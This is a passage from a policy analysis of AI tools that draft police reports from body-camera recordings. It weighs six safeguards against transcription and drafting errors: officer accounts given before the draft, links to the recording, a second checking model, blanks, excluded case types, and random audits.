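The ratings are weak evidence of British opinion in general. The researchers recruited mainly through networks connected to a police plan on race, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. Jorgensen and colleagues write that citing their work as support for adopting a technology would be a misuse of it. The participants' reasons are more useful than their ratings, and most of them concern whether anyone can check the output properly.

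### Six changes to the design

The table shows how six possible changes would deal with three errors: the false "reached into" from the pocket example, a "yes" that speech recognition invents after an officer asks to search a car, and the omission of an injury that the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud.

| Change | False "reached into" | Invented "yes" | Unmentioned injury |
|---|---|---|---|
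| The officer gives an account before seeing a draft | The account may contradict it | The account may contradict it | The officer may include it |
| Each sentence links to the recording | The video may show the hand | The audio has no answer | No help |
| A second system flags unsupported sentences | A flag is likely | A flag is likely only if the system checks the audio | No help |
| The tool leaves blanks | Helps if the model recognizes the gap | No help | A prompt about injuries may help |
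| The agency excludes serious cases | Helps only in those cases | Helps only in those cases | The officer may still forget it |
| Someone checks a random sample | Helps if the sample includes the report | Helps if the sample includes the report | Helps if the video shows the injury |

None of these changes reliably catches an officer who lies about something the camera missed.

### An account before the draft

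The officer would first describe the incident aloud or in writing, without seeing a draft, a transcript or the video. The system would store and lock that account before the software produced a draft. The officer could then correct the draft without altering the original account.

Draft One is already fairly close to this, because officers can speak or type details before it writes anything. But it first analyzes the transcript and shows the officer suggested questions, so the answers aren't independent of the recording. It also doesn't keep what the officer says or types. Axon could fix both problems by collecting the officer's details before the analysis and saving them.

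The evidence for this change is indirect. Spearing and colleagues showed that a false report can impair memory, but they didn't test whether giving an account first would help. If officers gave their account before reading the draft, the draft could still change their memory later, but there would be a record of what they said beforehand.

A 300-word spoken account takes about two minutes. Typing one would take most officers much longer, so the software would save little time. The department would also have another recording to store and disclose, and defense lawyers would look for differences between it and the report. Some differences would be innocent lapses, so police may be reluctant to record these accounts.

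### Links to the recording

A model could link each sentence it writes to a time in the recording. If a draft had 25 sentences and the officer played ten seconds for each, the check would take about four minutes, compared with 20 for the whole recording. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* advertises a single view of the draft, transcript and video, but the officer would still have to find the right passage.

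Links can also give false reassurance. The sentence about reaching into the pocket would probably link to "Your hand's right by your pocket", which comes from the right moment and seems to support it. To check the sentence, the officer would have to play the video and look at the hand, which an officer whose role doesn't allow playback couldn't do.

A doctor could use the links to the audio before signing. The links would stop working for everyone once the clinic deleted the audio, but keeping it would carry a privacy risk.

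### A second system that looks for errors

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested how well AI could describe police video and whether another model could catch its mistakes. They used 27 published recordings from British body cameras, 118 minutes in all. Four AI systems listed events such as handcuffing or Taser use, gave a start and end time for each, and transcribed the speech. A separate model then checked whether the video and audio supported each listed event.

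| System | Events the recording didn't support | Remarks missed or given to the wrong kind of speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own combination | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

These percentages don't apply to Draft One, which uses only audio and writes a narrative instead of a list of events. They are probably also higher than the rate of pure invention, because partly supported and uncertain events counted as unsupported. The recordings included many violent incidents, and routine stops might be easier. But the systems did worst on recordings full of shouting, where an accurate report may matter most.

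The timing was also imprecise. Even in the best system, when a listed event matched a real one, the overlap between their time spans averaged only 44% of the total period the two covered together. A link based on those times could start too late or stop too early.

The checking model did much better than the systems it checked. Two people judged 100 of the events without knowing which system had produced them or what the checker had decided. They settled on 75 supported events and 25 unsupported ones. The checker correctly rejected 24 of the 25 unsupported events and wrongly rejected 3 of the 75 supported ones. Because the sample included only 25 unsupported events, the checker's true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 20%.

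Suppose a system lists 1,000 events and 136 of them are unsupported. A checker that misses 4% of the unsupported events would let about 5 through, while one that misses 20% would let about 27 through. At the false-alarm rate in the test, the checker would also wrongly flag about 35 of the 864 good events. With the 4% checker, a person could concentrate on roughly 165 flagged events instead of all 1,000, which would be an improvement if people used the flags well.

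Mustafa and Husain didn't test that. They warn that links and automatic checks can make a wrong statement look verified. They recommend that a person check every event that goes into a record, which would use up much of the time AI drafting saves.

Police reports are harder to check against a recording because some of their most important details were never in it. A checker would flag an officer's true statement about the smell of alcohol just as it would flag an invented one, and after enough false flags, officers would probably start dismissing them. The software could mark the officer's own additions separately, which would also help lawyers trace where a sentence came from.

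Privacy is also a concern. Nemotron was the only general-purpose model in the test that a police force could run on its own computers, and it had the highest share of unsupported events. A force that wanted better results might have to send video from inside people's homes to an outside company.

Clinics could use a checker too, but it would need the audio to catch anything that speech recognition had invented, such as the line about taking Metformin.

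### Blanks and excluded cases

In the Carnegie Mellon assault case, the correct draft would have reported that the victim didn't go to a medical facility and left a blank for the reason. Draft One already leaves blanks, and according to Axon (2025) it also warns officers when a transcript is of low quality. But it is hard to get a model to detect its own guesses. "The victim refused transport" is such a common sentence in police reports that the model may write it instead of leaving a blank.

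Making a model more cautious can also make it leave out things people said, as happened with the Malay version of Whisper. And a hurried officer can fill a blank with a guess, though the guess would at least be the officer's own.

Agencies can exclude serious cases from AI drafting. Draft One blocks felonies and arrests by default, and agencies can also block any of 12 incident types, including sexual offenses. But Stanley reported in 2024 that Axon executives described most active agencies as "using it on all incidents", which can be as sensitive as the one in the Texas report.

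Stanley's paper also points to a deeper problem with excluding serious cases, which is that AI drafts remain in the minor cases, where an error is least likely to come to light. A serious case usually has witnesses, footage and lawyers with time to study them, while a minor one may rest on the report alone. Each error does less damage in a minor case, but minor cases are far more common. The Federation's plan to begin with minor reports has the same weakness.

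Excluding reports in which a lot depends on one sentence might work better. An agency could keep AI away from searches, uses of force and suspects' statements, whatever the charge, and still allow it for a report of a stolen bicycle. The agency could not use AI for the pocket report, even if the officer had found nothing. It would lose some of the savings, probably including those on its longest reports.

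### Checking a random sample

Police in Boulder tried a monthly audit comparing AI-assisted reports with video, and police in Oklahoma City tried comparing AI-assisted reports with reports written by officers. The Federation mentions both as possible models but doesn't give their results.

An audit of this kind would pick signed reports at random. A reviewer would watch each recording in full, list every statement in the report that the recording contradicts or doesn't support, and tell the prosecutor about any that matter. If each report took 20 minutes of video and ten minutes of reading, 50 reports would take 25 hours. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office produced about 750 AI-assisted reports a month, so a monthly sample of 50 would cover one in 15.

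If 5% of signed reports contained a false detail, a monthly sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would drop to about 40%, but over a year the department would check 600 reports and almost certainly find some. Sampling can therefore reveal that a fault exists, but it doesn't help defendants whose reports weren't checked.

The department would learn more if it had saved the original drafts. The reviewer could then count how many errors the software made and how many of those the officers removed. Comparing the AI-assisted reports with a sample that officers wrote unaided would show whether AI had made the records worse or better.

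The main drawbacks of checking reports against footage are the staff time it takes and the loss of privacy for the people recorded, since another stranger would watch what may have been a terrible day for them. Participants in the British workshop were fairly open to having AI review footage for officer misconduct, partly because it would add a check without replacing anyone's work. They worried that supervisors wouldn't have time to watch the footage themselves and would rely too much on the software. They also pointed out that officers sometimes have their cameras off, which leaves a reviewer with nothing to compare with the report.
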